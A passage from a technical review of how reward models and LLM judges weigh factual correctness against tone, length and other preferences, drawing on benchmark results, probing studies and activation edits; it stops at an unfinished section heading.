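The two middle columns allow a rough comparison of truth and tone. Suppose a true answer has a lead of $T$ over a false one, and an assertive answer has a lead of $C$ over a hedged one. The true answer then leads by $T + C$ when it is the assertive one and by $T - C$ when it is the hedged one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer picked with share $P$ has a lead of $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, which gives leads of 2.13 and 0.09 for Llama-3-8B. Half their sum is $T = 1.11$ and half their difference is $C = 1.02$, so tone counted for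 nearly as much as truth. For GPT-4o, $T$ is 2.57 and $C$ is 0.34, so truth counted for more than seven times as much as tone.

These ratios are averages over easy and hard questions. A judge that always caught some errors and never noticed others could produce the same ratios as one that partly noticed every error. The judges also date from 2023 and 2024.

In every row, a hedged true answer did worse against a plain false answer than against an assertive false one. The judges penalized hedging more than they rewarded assertiveness. Some of the assertive answers read oddly, such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which may have lowered their scores. But *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found the same order in a trained reward model, which gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, assertive ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

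Hedging alone can reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6 per cent of comparisons. After the EMBER researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, it won only 22.8 per cent.

Some newer tests use only part of the crossed design. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) makes wrong answers assertive and right answers hedged, and compares ways to help judges resist the effect of tone. The test is demanding, but without the opposite pairing it can't show whether a judge preferred a wrong answer because of its tone or because the judge missed the error. *BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates reward models on a benchmark with subsets for assertiveness, length and authority. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses a cleaner method, assigning hedged, neutral or confident wording at random, independently of whether an explanation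 contains an error, and changing single words so that length stays nearly the same.

### When it is reasonable to prefer confidence

Like a rater who can't check an answer, a grader that doesn't know it can reasonably treat tone as evidence. In the tests for *Wrong with Confidence*, language models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Bayes' rule shows what a grader should conclude from the wording of such an answer:

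| Credence before considering tone | Credence if hedged | Credence if unhedged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Suppose one answer is hedged and another is not, exactly one of them is right, and the wording of each depends only on whether it is correct. By the same arithmetic, a grader that judges only correctness should pick the unhedged answer unless, before considering the wording, it gave the hedged one at least a 72 per cent chance of being right. It will sometimes reward a confident falsehood over a hedged truth, but it will be right more often than if it ignored the wording. People reason this way too. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedges placed only on wrong moves cut acceptance of those moves from 59 to 34 per cent.

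Some policies' wording is much more informative. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) sorted the answers that language models gave from memory by how certain they sounded. When one model, Qwen, expressed confidence, 79.9 per cent of its answers were correct, against 28.3 per cent when it said it was unsure. But about two thirds of its answers contained neither kind of wording. In other tests, stated confidence is uninformative or misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models guess which of several texts a teenager had written. Three of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, stated higher confidence when they were wrong. Confidence varied much more between models than between right and wrong guesses, so a grader that compares answers from different models may learn mostly which model wrote them.

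How useful tone is therefore depends on where the answers come from, and training can make it useless, as in Leng and colleagues' experiment, where the AUCs were near 0.5. A reward model that learned a sound rule about tone from its training data will keep applying it after the policy has learned to sound confident about everything. Length raises a similar problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that reward scores rise with length when the extra words carry real information, so some of the correlation is legitimate, and a developer who removed all of it would lose useful signal.

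Giving a grader better information should show whether it uses tone as evidence of correctness or simply prefers certain tones, as it would with human raters. If tone matters only as evidence, its effect should shrink as the grader's confidence in the facts increases, as in the table, and disappear when the grader has a reliable answer key.

In the other part of EMBER, judges were given a reference answer and marked single answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o accepted 92.7 per cent of GPT-4's correct answers when they were worded plainly and 73.7 per cent when they were hedged. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0 to 47.8 per cent. Llama-3-70B's fell by only 3.0 points, and GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Human judges, who also had reference answers, were right 87.3 per cent of the time on plain answers and 87.0 per cent on hedged ones.

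The losses for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B are hard to explain as inference about truth, since a phrase of doubt gives no information about whether an answer matches the key. Signal detection theory, which *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies to judges of questions about images, helps describe these losses by separating a stricter standard from a poorer ability to tell right from wrong. Hedging also reduced the share of wrong answers that Llama-3-8B accepted, from 53.2 to 12.8 per cent. The AUC calculated from its two acceptance rates fell only from 0.71 to 0.68, so most of the change was a stricter standard for both right and wrong answers.

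That still doesn't prove that judges are indifferent to truth. Some hedges in EMBER are strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a judge might read this as a refusal to commit. The experiments with swapped keys also showed that judges rely on keys only partly, so tone could still act as evidence. Using milder hedges, and questions that the judge can answer on its own, would reduce both doubts.

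A standard reward model usually has no answer key, but researchers can choose facts for which it reliably scores the truth above an error. In an example from Nikulkov, a reward model's score for "Rome" as the capital of Italy fell when the answer also called it "The City of Love". A researcher could collect errors that lower the score in plain wording, then state the false version confidently and hedge the true one. If confidence still moved the score as much on these facts as on obscure ones, the effect could not be explained by the model inferring correctness from confidence. If the effect shrank as the penalty for the error grew, the reward model would be behaving like the grader in the Bayesian table.

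Comparing weak graders with strong ones is a poor substitute for that test. In EMBER, tone affects stronger judges less, which fits the inference account because they know more of the answers. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that stronger judges are also less affected by the order in which two answers appear. Swapping the order changed 32.0 per cent of verdicts from the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 11.7 and 14.7 per cent of those from the MiniMax models. Order is not evidence of truth, so stronger judges must be less prone to some biases for reasons other than knowing the answer.

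## What benchmarks and scaling studies show

In researchers' tests, reward models that get better at telling true answers from false ones often get better at predicting people's preferences too. But a larger base model, different training data or even a reworded prompt can change one a good deal and barely affect the other, which suggests that they are not the same ability.

### Training on 15 million forum votes

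Wang and colleagues looked for scaling laws while building *WorldPM*, a series of reward models from Alibaba's Qwen team. They took questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, drew two answers to each with different vote totals, and counted the answer with more votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million pairs. They trained models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair once, and tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on three kinds of test:

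| Kind of test | What the reward model compares | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | A sound answer and one with a factual error inserted, or one that is off-topic or incomplete | Loss falls steadily at every size |
| Checkable answers | A right and a wrong answer in science, general knowledge, mathematics, coding or instruction following | Loss falls on all six tests at 72 billion parameters, weakly on two at 7 billion, on none at 1.5 billion |
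| Preferences | Two answers that crowd voters, trained annotators or GPT-4 have compared or rated | Loss soon levels off or rises at every size |

All the models were trained on the same kind of votes, so the labels can't explain why only the largest improved on every checkable test. A plausible explanation is that StackExchange voters tend to favour correct answers and every model learned this tendency, but only the largest had encoded enough facts to identify those answers. On this account, training raised the weight $w$ on truth, while the base model supplied the credence $p$. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that a larger model is needed to bring out preferences for objective knowledge.

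The 7-billion model's loss rose on GPQA and on one of the coding tests. Loss can rise without the model's rankings getting worse, because it also depends on the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose a reward model picks the correct answer in 55 of 100 pairs. If it always scores its choice 0.5 higher than the other answer, the average loss is 0.70, about the same as for a model that scores every answer equally. If the gap grows to 2, the loss is 1.03, although the model makes the same choices. A reward model that puts increasing weight on a poor signal of correctness would produce this kind of rise.

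The preference tests give the clearest hint that recognising correct answers and predicting what people would choose are separate abilities. During a single training run, the largest model improved at the first but not the second. If both tests drew on one ability, its loss should have fallen on both.

### Why the preference tests stayed flat

Wang and colleagues suspect that style is responsible. Early in training, their models relied on length and formatting even more than the StackExchange voters did. The models predicted the voters' choice 82 per cent of the time when the longer answer had won and 57 per cent when the shorter one had. Nearly all the later improvement came on pairs where the shorter answer had won. But crowd voters and GPT-4 often reward length and formatting, so a reward model that has stopped doing so will disagree with them more.

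To test this, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for length and formatting to each score, choosing the bonus that best fit the preference labels. With this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model generally beat the 7-billion-parameter one, though it remained slightly behind on GPT-4's labels.

The explanation works better for model size than for training data. Even after the adjustment, more training didn't improve the preference results, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. The adjustment also barely changed the results on the set rated by trained annotators, where the loss had also failed to fall. Disagreement among people may partly explain this. If people split 60–40 on a pair, no reward model can predict their individual choices more than 60 per cent of the time.

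Style bias is also partly compatible with the two-abilities reading. It implies that the models improved at judging content while moving away from the voters' taste in presentation, and one score can still track those two things separately. But "facts" and "preferences" may be the wrong names for them, since content includes relevance and completeness as well as truth.

Wang and colleagues then trained their models further on ordinary preference data. These are the results with a set of 800,000 pairs, adjusted for style. The crowd votes come from Chatbot Arena, and the MMLU-Pro questions test general knowledge.

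| Training | Crowd votes, 7 billion | Crowd votes, 72 billion | MMLU-Pro, 7 billion | MMLU-Pro, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data only | 66.2% | 68.1% | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Forum votes, then preference data | 66.8% | 68.9% | 70.3% | 79.3% |

The larger base model added 9 to 11 points on MMLU-Pro but only about 2 on the crowd votes. The 15 million forum votes added 0.3 points to the larger model's MMLU-Pro score, which fits the idea that a reward model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. But voters disagree with one another, so 2 points may be a larger share of the possible improvement than it looks.

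Within RM-Bench, size also matters more for hard pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, than for easy pairs, in which the correct answer does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces the scores of the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 54.8 per cent, close to guessing, for the version built on Qwen3-0.6B to 70.1 per cent for the one built on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on easy pairs rose only from 90.3 to 91.9 per cent. Size isn't the only factor, because a version built on Llama 3.1 8B reached 86.5 per cent on hard pairs. Reward models inherit other differences from their base models too.

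### A factuality test that language models labelled

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with a section on factuality. The section contains 475 questions that people had asked chatbots, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Nine language models wrote the answers. Some of the inaccurate answers contain mistakes the models made naturally, and others contain subtle errors the researchers told them to make. One inaccurate answer about cricket, for example, includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes.

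GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each group of four, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30 per cent of questions on which the two models disagreed. Natural mistakes were harder for reward models to catch than planted ones. Planted errors may therefore contain clues other than their falsehood, so the steady gains on planted flaws in *WorldPM* warrant caution.

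| Grader | Type | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5 72B) | LLM judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 82.7% |
| Malik and colleagues' own (Llama 3.1 70B) | Reward model | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 75.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 67.4% |

These factuality scores date from 2025. Overall benchmark scores in *Skill-RM* (June 2026) suggest that reward models that output a single score have changed little since then. The same Skywork model still led this group with 84.1, the same overall score as in 2025.

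Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is surprisingly low, given that it had helped to write the labels. When Malik and colleagues asked it which answer was most accurate, it chose the labelled answer on every question they kept. When they asked it to pick the best answer or to rate each one out of ten, it favoured the labelled answer only 73.3 per cent of the time. Some of the gap may be noise, since a model can answer a close question differently the second time and ratings out of ten often tie. But a judge asked for the "best" answer may also weigh accuracy against other qualities, so Claude may have favoured other answers even when it could tell which was most accurate.

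Malik and colleagues' labelling method limits what the scores can measure. If GPT-4o and Claude make the same factual error, it is labelled as the right answer, and a grader that correctly rejects it loses a point. Facts that only one of them gets right tend to drop out of the test. A high score therefore means that a grader agrees with the shared judgments of two models from 2024 and 2025, and the test can't measure how well it judges facts that those models lack.

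*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 factuality questions that its statistical method had flagged as suspicious and found that about half had wrong labels. Because of this selection, that figure does not estimate the error rate across the benchmark. In one mislabelled question, a user asks for a description of a "frozen Venusian planet". The answer labelled correct points out that Venus is hot, while one labelled inaccurate explains this and then gives the fictional description the user wanted. In some of the other flagged cases, the label was right but most models had chosen a smoother wrong answer.

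Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, which lets us compare the effects of knowledge and labels. They trained five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters separately on two preference datasets, Tulu (270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o) and Skywork (80,000 pairs selected from existing collections). For all five, Tulu gave higher factuality scores, by 8.5 to 12.9 points, and Skywork gave higher scores for staying on topic, by 7.4 to 22.4 points. When they trained on both datasets together, moving from an 8-billion to a 70-billion-parameter base model raised factuality by only about 7 points.

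The base model's knowledge was the same in each comparison, so the labels must have affected how much of that knowledge the score reflected. However, GPT-4o both judged the Tulu pairs and labelled the test, so part of the gain may come from the reward model learning GPT-4o's opinions rather than rewarding truth more.

### Verifiable answers and crowd votes

Checking answers with a program avoids this circularity. Frick and colleagues call their pair of datasets Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE. For the correctness part, four language models answered questions from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, 32 times each. Every comparison sets a right answer against a wrong one that the same model gave to the same question. The mistakes are natural, and the two answers usually resemble each other more than answers from different models would. The preference part consists of votes from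 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. Here are some of the 2024 results:

| Grader | Agreement with votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 67.3% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arena-Hard prompt | 64.3% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3% | 59% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% |
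| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 46% |

NaiveVerbosityModel appears to choose the longer answer, since it agreed with only 6.1 per cent of the votes for a shorter answer. It predicted votes slightly better than a reward model with 340 billion parameters, but did worse than chance on correctness. A grader can therefore agree with people fairly well without any factual knowledge.

The choice of judge prompt also affected correctness scores more than agreement with votes. The Arena-Hard prompt makes the judge reason first and asks for answers that are helpful, relevant and concise, while the AlpacaEval prompt asks only which answer people would think best. Compared with the AlpacaEval prompt, the Arena-Hard prompt raised Claude's correctness score by 9 points but its agreement with votes by only 2. It raised Llama's correctness score by 4 points and lowered its agreement with votes by 1. The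 models' weights, and so their knowledge, were the same under both prompts.

The developer's goal determines which score matters more. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B and let Chatbot Arena users vote on the results. A reward model's agreement with earlier votes predicted these new votes better than correctness did because, they write, "correctness and human preference do not necessarily align". When they adjusted the new votes for style, agreement became a slightly weaker predictor, while correctness predicted the votes as well as before.

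### A newer kind of reward model

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, report newer PPE results and change the form of the reward. They freeze a trained reward model's network and replace its final layer with a small diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a reward. Running the diffusion model 32 times gives a spread of rewards, which can represent disagreement between people. They use the average as the score.

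The reward model FsfairX agreed with 63.1 per cent of the PPE votes and scored 61.1 per cent on correctness. One version kept its network frozen but used a new final part, trained to predict ratings of 19 qualities. This version agreed with 62.5 per cent of the votes and scored 63.8 per cent on correctness. Since the hidden states were the same, FsfairX's own score seems to have left some evidence of correctness unused. The gain is small, however, and both the training data and the design of the final part had changed. The new version also did worse on RM-Bench, at 68.8 against 71.7 per cent.

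Wang, He and colleagues also examined a dataset in which several people had rated the same answers from 0 to 4. The ratings differed by at least two points for 43.5 per cent of answers on helpfulness and 42.0 per cent on correctness. Asking people to rate correctness separately therefore doesn't ensure they will agree on it.

Abstaining on the 30 per cent of cases where the spread of rewards was widest raised the reward model's accuracy on the remaining mathematics questions by 6.2 points, but on the remaining MMLU-Pro questions by only 1.9 points. A narrow spread doesn't rule out missing knowledge, and neither does agreement between reward models trained from different seeds.

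### What correlations can establish

*Diffusion Reward Models* lists PPE scores for 21 graders. Across all 21, the correlation between agreement with votes and correctness is 0.78, but four graders account for most of it. Skywork-Reward-V2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do well on both tests, and a reward model called QRM-Gemma does badly on both. Among the other 17, the correlation is 0.05, so the overall figure seems to be weak evidence of a single underlying ability.

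Malik and colleagues report a similar pattern in RewardBench 2. Across 17 of their reward models, scores on the two parts of PPE have a correlation of 0.93. The correlation falls to 0.63 without the three models they deliberately trained on data with flipped preferences.

The lower figures are unreliable too. Removing the best and worst graders narrows the range of scores, which weakens almost any correlation, and with 17 graders a measured value of 0.05 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.5. Together, the figures show that very good graders tend to do well on both tasks and very bad ones poorly on both. They are much weaker evidence that, of two similar graders, the one that scores higher on one test will also score higher on the other.

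Even a perfect correlation between scores on factual and preference tests would not show that reward models use one mechanism for both. Suppose developers with more money always bought both better base models and more careful labels. Their reward models would then do better on both tests, even if they had separate modules for facts and preferences. The tests also overlap, since people voting in the preference test sometimes choose an answer because it is correct. A weak correlation between two reliable tests does show that they don't measure exactly the same thing, but the difference could come from a preference for long answers rather than a separate store of facts.

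Changing one part of a grader while holding the rest fixed gives better evidence. The judge-prompt comparisons kept the weights fixed, and the comparisons of the Tulu and Skywork datasets kept the base model fixed. In both cases, the correctness score changed without a matching change in the other score. This suggests that the two scores are partly distinct in behaviour, but it doesn't show that the network has separate signals for them, because reweighting many overlapping features could have the same effect.

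## What is found inside reward models

Benchmark scores can't show whether a reward model has separate signals for truth and for what people like. Researchers look for these signals in the model's hidden state, and their simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of an answer from the hidden state. To train one, they run many answers through the reward model without changing its weights and record the hidden state for each. If the probe works on new answers, the hidden state contains information about that property.

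A successful probe doesn't show that the score depends on the information the probe reads. For example, a hidden state could consist of two numbers, the first being 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and the second measuring polish from 0 to 1. A probe could read truth perfectly from the first number. But if the final weights are 0.1 for truth and 2 for polish, a false answer with full polish scores 1.9, while a true answer with half as much polish scores 1.1. The first section called this indifference. Under ignorance, the first number would be unrelated to truth, and the probe would fail.

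A probe can therefore help to show whether a reward model misranks answers because it lacks the relevant information or because its score doesn't use it. A researcher would train the probe on answers whose truth someone had checked, then apply it to pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. If the probe usually picks out the true answer in those pairs, the network has information that the score doesn't use. If it does no better than chance, the information is probably missing, although the network could also store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read. A probe trained on labels from people who checked few facts will learn to detect what those people believed.

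### Probing for correctness

*Probing Preference Representations* tests reward models in this way with a benchmark called MRMBench. It covers six properties of an answer: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The correctness labels come from HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated from 0 to 4, rather than from an answer key. *Probing Preference Representations* merges the ratings into two classes for an easy version of the test and three for a hard version. For correctness, the researchers trained each probe on 12,996 answers and tested it on 1,038 others. These are some of the accuracies:

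| Model | Harmlessness, two classes | Correctness, two classes | Correctness, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM (Llama 3.1 8B) | 90.9% | 72.6% | 51.5% |
| QRM (Llama 3.1 8B) | 86.5% | 70.3% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, baseline | 80.4% | 69.4% | 46.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 74.5% | 28.2% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 74.5% | 27.2% |

The first two reward models beat the baseline by 6 to 11 points on harmlessness but by only 1 to 3 points on two-class correctness. This would make sense if preference training mostly taught them what people want and added little to their knowledge. But the paper is unclear about how much preference training the baseline had, so the comparison is only suggestive.

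The last two rows give a more serious reason to doubt the two-class scores. Two different reward models have identical two-class scores for correctness, the highest in the paper's main results, yet both do worse than random guessing with three classes. Their probes may have given nearly every answer the same label, which works well when most test answers share that label. If so, labeling every answer correct would have matched or beaten the probes of all 16 models in those results, and the two-class scores would be poor evidence that any of these networks encodes correctness.

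The researchers also trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. Probe accuracy on a property had a correlation above 0.8 with the policy's performance on that property. However, the reward models differed in base model and in the amount of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, so better training could have improved both the probes and the policies even if the policies did not benefit from the particular signal that a probe detected.

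To find out which properties a score relies on, the researchers measured how far an answer's hidden state lay from the centres of groups of rated answers, and interpreted a short distance as reliance on that property. Distance alone cannot show this, because the score depends on the final weights, and two hidden states equally far from a centre can have very different scores. Distance was still useful for choosing which answers to drop during training. The policy's win rate was 62.5 per cent when the researchers dropped answers far from every centre, compared with 57.3 per cent for ordinary training and 54.3 per cent when they dropped the same number at random. This may work because answers far from every centre are unlike those the reward model has learned to score.

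### Which parts of the network move the score

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, traces the score back to the components that produce it. The study covers two reward models with 8 billion parameters, an earlier Skywork model and one called ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers. A layer contains an attention component, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward component, which processes the information at each word. Every component adds a list of numbers to a running total, which becomes the hidden state. Setting aside a final rescaling step, the score splits into one contribution from each component:

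$$r = w_r^\top h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\left(w_r^\top a_\ell + w_r^\top m_\ell\right) + b$$

Here $w_r$ is the list of final weights, $h_0$ is the starting total, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what attention and the feed-forward component add in layer $\ell$, and $b$ is a constant.

By this measure, the last feed-forward component is nearly always important. For both reward models, it was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. But a large contribution to the sum doesn't show where the network distinguishes good answers from bad ones. To test that, Nadaf ran the preferred answer through the network again, replaced one component's output with its output for the rejected answer, and measured how much the score changed.

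The two methods ranked the components differently. For a helpfulness pair scored by the Skywork model, the last three feed-forward components made the largest contributions, of 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. Swapping had the largest effects in the first two feed-forward components, at 30.31 and 11.53 points. Nadaf compared the two rankings for three kinds of pair in each reward model, and the highest of the six correlations was only 0.13. Each correlation came from a single pair of answers, so the exact values mean little. The large effects in the first layer don't show that preferences form there, because early components still represent the words themselves, and swapping them changes the text that every later layer works with.

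It is hard to tell whether reward models handle facts and preferences in separate parts of the network. In the Skywork model, nearly the same ten components contributed most to scores on correctness, helpfulness, safety and verbosity. The overlap between any two lists was at least 0.82, where 1 means identical lists. In ArmoRM, it was between 0.43 and 0.67. But Nadaf's results show that a component's contribution to a score is a poor guide to its causal effect, and one component can carry several signals at once. When Nadaf swapped components instead, the Skywork model's score on a correctness pair depended most on attention in the middle layers, while its score on a helpfulness pair did not. Nadaf tested only one pair of each kind, so the difference could come from the particular texts.

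Nadaf also used pairs of contrasting texts to find directions in the hidden state that correspond to concepts, then added those directions to the network's running total. Adding the confidence direction raised the Skywork score by about 0.77 points per unit, and adding the hedging direction raised it by about 0.71. Since these concepts are near opposites, both directions probably contained something else that the reward model scores highly, such as being a well-formed answer. A direction found this way may therefore represent more than the concept it is named for.

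### A reward model with labelled outputs

ArmoRM builds its score from probes. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze the network of FsfairX, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, and fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs to ratings of different qualities, a step they describe as linear probing. A gate, a small network that reads the prompt, sets how much each output counts towards the final score.

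The ArmoRM documentation by Wang, Xiong and colleagues reports that adding new layers to FsfairX and training them on additional ratings raised its RewardBench score from 86.4 to 97.3 for reasoning and from 65.1 to 76.8 for difficult chat comparisons. The score for ordinary chat fell slightly. Like the frozen-network test in *Diffusion Reward Models*, this suggests that FsfairX's own score left useful information unused. The result is good evidence of something like indifference, but it mostly concerns judging mathematics and code, not recalling isolated facts. The new layers also learned from the added ratings, so the improvement doesn't come from reweighting the old score alone.

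ArmoRM has 19 outputs, including one for correctness, one for truthfulness and one for honesty. Each output predicts a rating, although a developer might expect from these names to be able to inspect the model's judgment of facts separately from its preferences. The correctness output estimates how HelpSteer's annotators would rate an answer, and the truthfulness output does the same for another dataset, UltraFeedback, so both can reproduce the raters' factual mistakes.

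The labels can also be a poor explanation of the final score. In the documentation's example, a user asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and gets a list of words. The three outputs with the largest coefficients are code complexity (0.20), verbosity (−0.11) and instruction following (0.08), although the question doesn't involve code. A large coefficient doesn't always mean a large contribution, since the output it multiplies may be small, but a developer could not tell from the names whether factual accuracy affected this score. The individual outputs are better as predictions of ratings. Rescaled to HelpSteer's scale, the prediction for correctness is 2.86 and the actual rating is 3.

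Testing whether the truthfulness output tracks truth requires pairs of answers that differ in truth and little else. In ordinary preference data, the better answer is often clearer and more complete as well as more accurate, so the output could predict people's choices without measuring truth. It could also measure truth well and still fail to predict their choices, if people chose for other reasons. Even if the output passed a careful test, the gate could give it too little weight to affect the overall score much.

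### Removing a bias without removing knowledge

If a bias has its own direction in the hidden state, a developer should be able to remove it and leave the reward model's knowledge alone. *One Bias After Another* tries this on five reward models, four recent ones and an older one built on a network called DeBERTa. To find the direction for hedging, the researchers wrote each answer in two ways, once as a plain statement and once after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They averaged the hidden states for each version, took the difference between the averages, and scaled it to length one to get a direction $p$. They then edited the hidden state:

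$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, this removes the hidden state's entire component along $p$. The edit comes just before the final weighted sum, so it is equivalent to changing the final weights. It does not change the earlier layers or any facts they encode.

Before the edit, all five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer was hedged. The edit reduced this bias in every model, and the average score on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 per cent.

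After the edit, a reward model still preferred the direct version on questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, but switched to preferring the hedged version where it ranked them wrongly. A general dislike of hedging had apparently obscured a more sensible pattern, in which the preferred tone depended on whether the model could answer the question. This is some of the best evidence that a reward model represents its knowledge separately from at least one of its preferences, since the researchers changed the preference while largely preserving the model's ability to pick correct answers.

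The separation isn't always clean. In another test, the researchers added a low, medium or high confidence label to correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest score. They then measured how well the preferred confidence level correlated with whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first. In the table, full strength means $\alpha = 1$ and half strength means $\alpha = 0.5$:

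| Reward model | No edit | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Allen AI (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Fully removing the directions for confidence doubled the correlation for the Qwen-based model but eliminated most of it for the two Llama-based models. In the Llama-based models, these directions seem to carry useful information about correctness as well as a bias. A developer can't simply delete the bias and keep the information, although a weaker edit slightly helps one of the two models.

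The same method reduced biases about an answer's length and its position in a list. Some recent reward models penalised long answers, probably because their developers had tried too hard to stop them from favouring length. With the length edit, the average accuracy of best-of-64 selection on school mathematics problems rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

Sycophancy was hard to edit out of the reward models. The researchers took only questions on which a model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's suggestion between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. When the researchers tried to remove the direction for agreeing with the user, the models also became less likely to favour the user's suggestion when it was correct.

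This doesn't prove that the reward models preferred agreement to truth, because a user's suggestion, like a confident tone, can serve as evidence. If the suggestion serves only as evidence, agreement should become rare on questions where the correct answer had a large lead before the suggestion was added. A weak model will also get some questions right by luck, which may explain part of DeBERTa's 63 per cent. Either explanation is consistent with the entanglement, because agreement with the user is the same feature of an answer whether the user is right or wrong.

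The researchers also found that reward scores vary with how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models, another bias they class as too complex for a simple edit. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of those models. The base model that a reward model is built on may also contribute to its biases. Two of the Skywork models in the sycophancy test have 8 billion parameters and share a training process. The one built on Qwen3 sided with wrong users 24 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the one built on Llama 3.1.

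### Values that come from pretraining

Reward models get values as well as knowledge from their base models. In an earlier study, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest as answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

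Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined this difference in ten leading reward models. They used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a one-token answer to a prompt, to find the highest- and lowest-scoring answers without relying on a sample. They used 54 prompts, half asking about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared the rankings of words that psychologists had already sorted into categories. These included "agency" words, which concern individual goals, such as success and ability, and "communion" words, which concern relationships, such as love and family.

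On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The difference was moderate overall but visible among the ten highest-scoring tokens. On average, these included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

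Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare two language models across their whole vocabularies, they used

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a token. The logarithms alone would exaggerate differences between tokens that neither model would ever write. For example, a token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a log difference of 6.9, but a score of only about 0.000003. A token with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 scores 0.44. In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol.

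They then trained their own reward models from these two bases, with the same preference data and settings. The gap between the bases was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training on 77,000 pairs. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of the difference. That was not enough for reward models built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. Two other reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a step to preserve the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

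One-word answers are a narrow test of values. A base model's high probability for "Love" may only reflect how people answer such questions in its training text, which would make it closer to a prediction than a preference. But once a reward model gives the word a higher score, training will push a policy towards it, wherever that score came from. This complicates the rough division in which facts come from pretraining and preferences come from labels. A developer who changes the base model to get better knowledge may also change the values, even if the preference data stays the same.

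### What a forced separation separates

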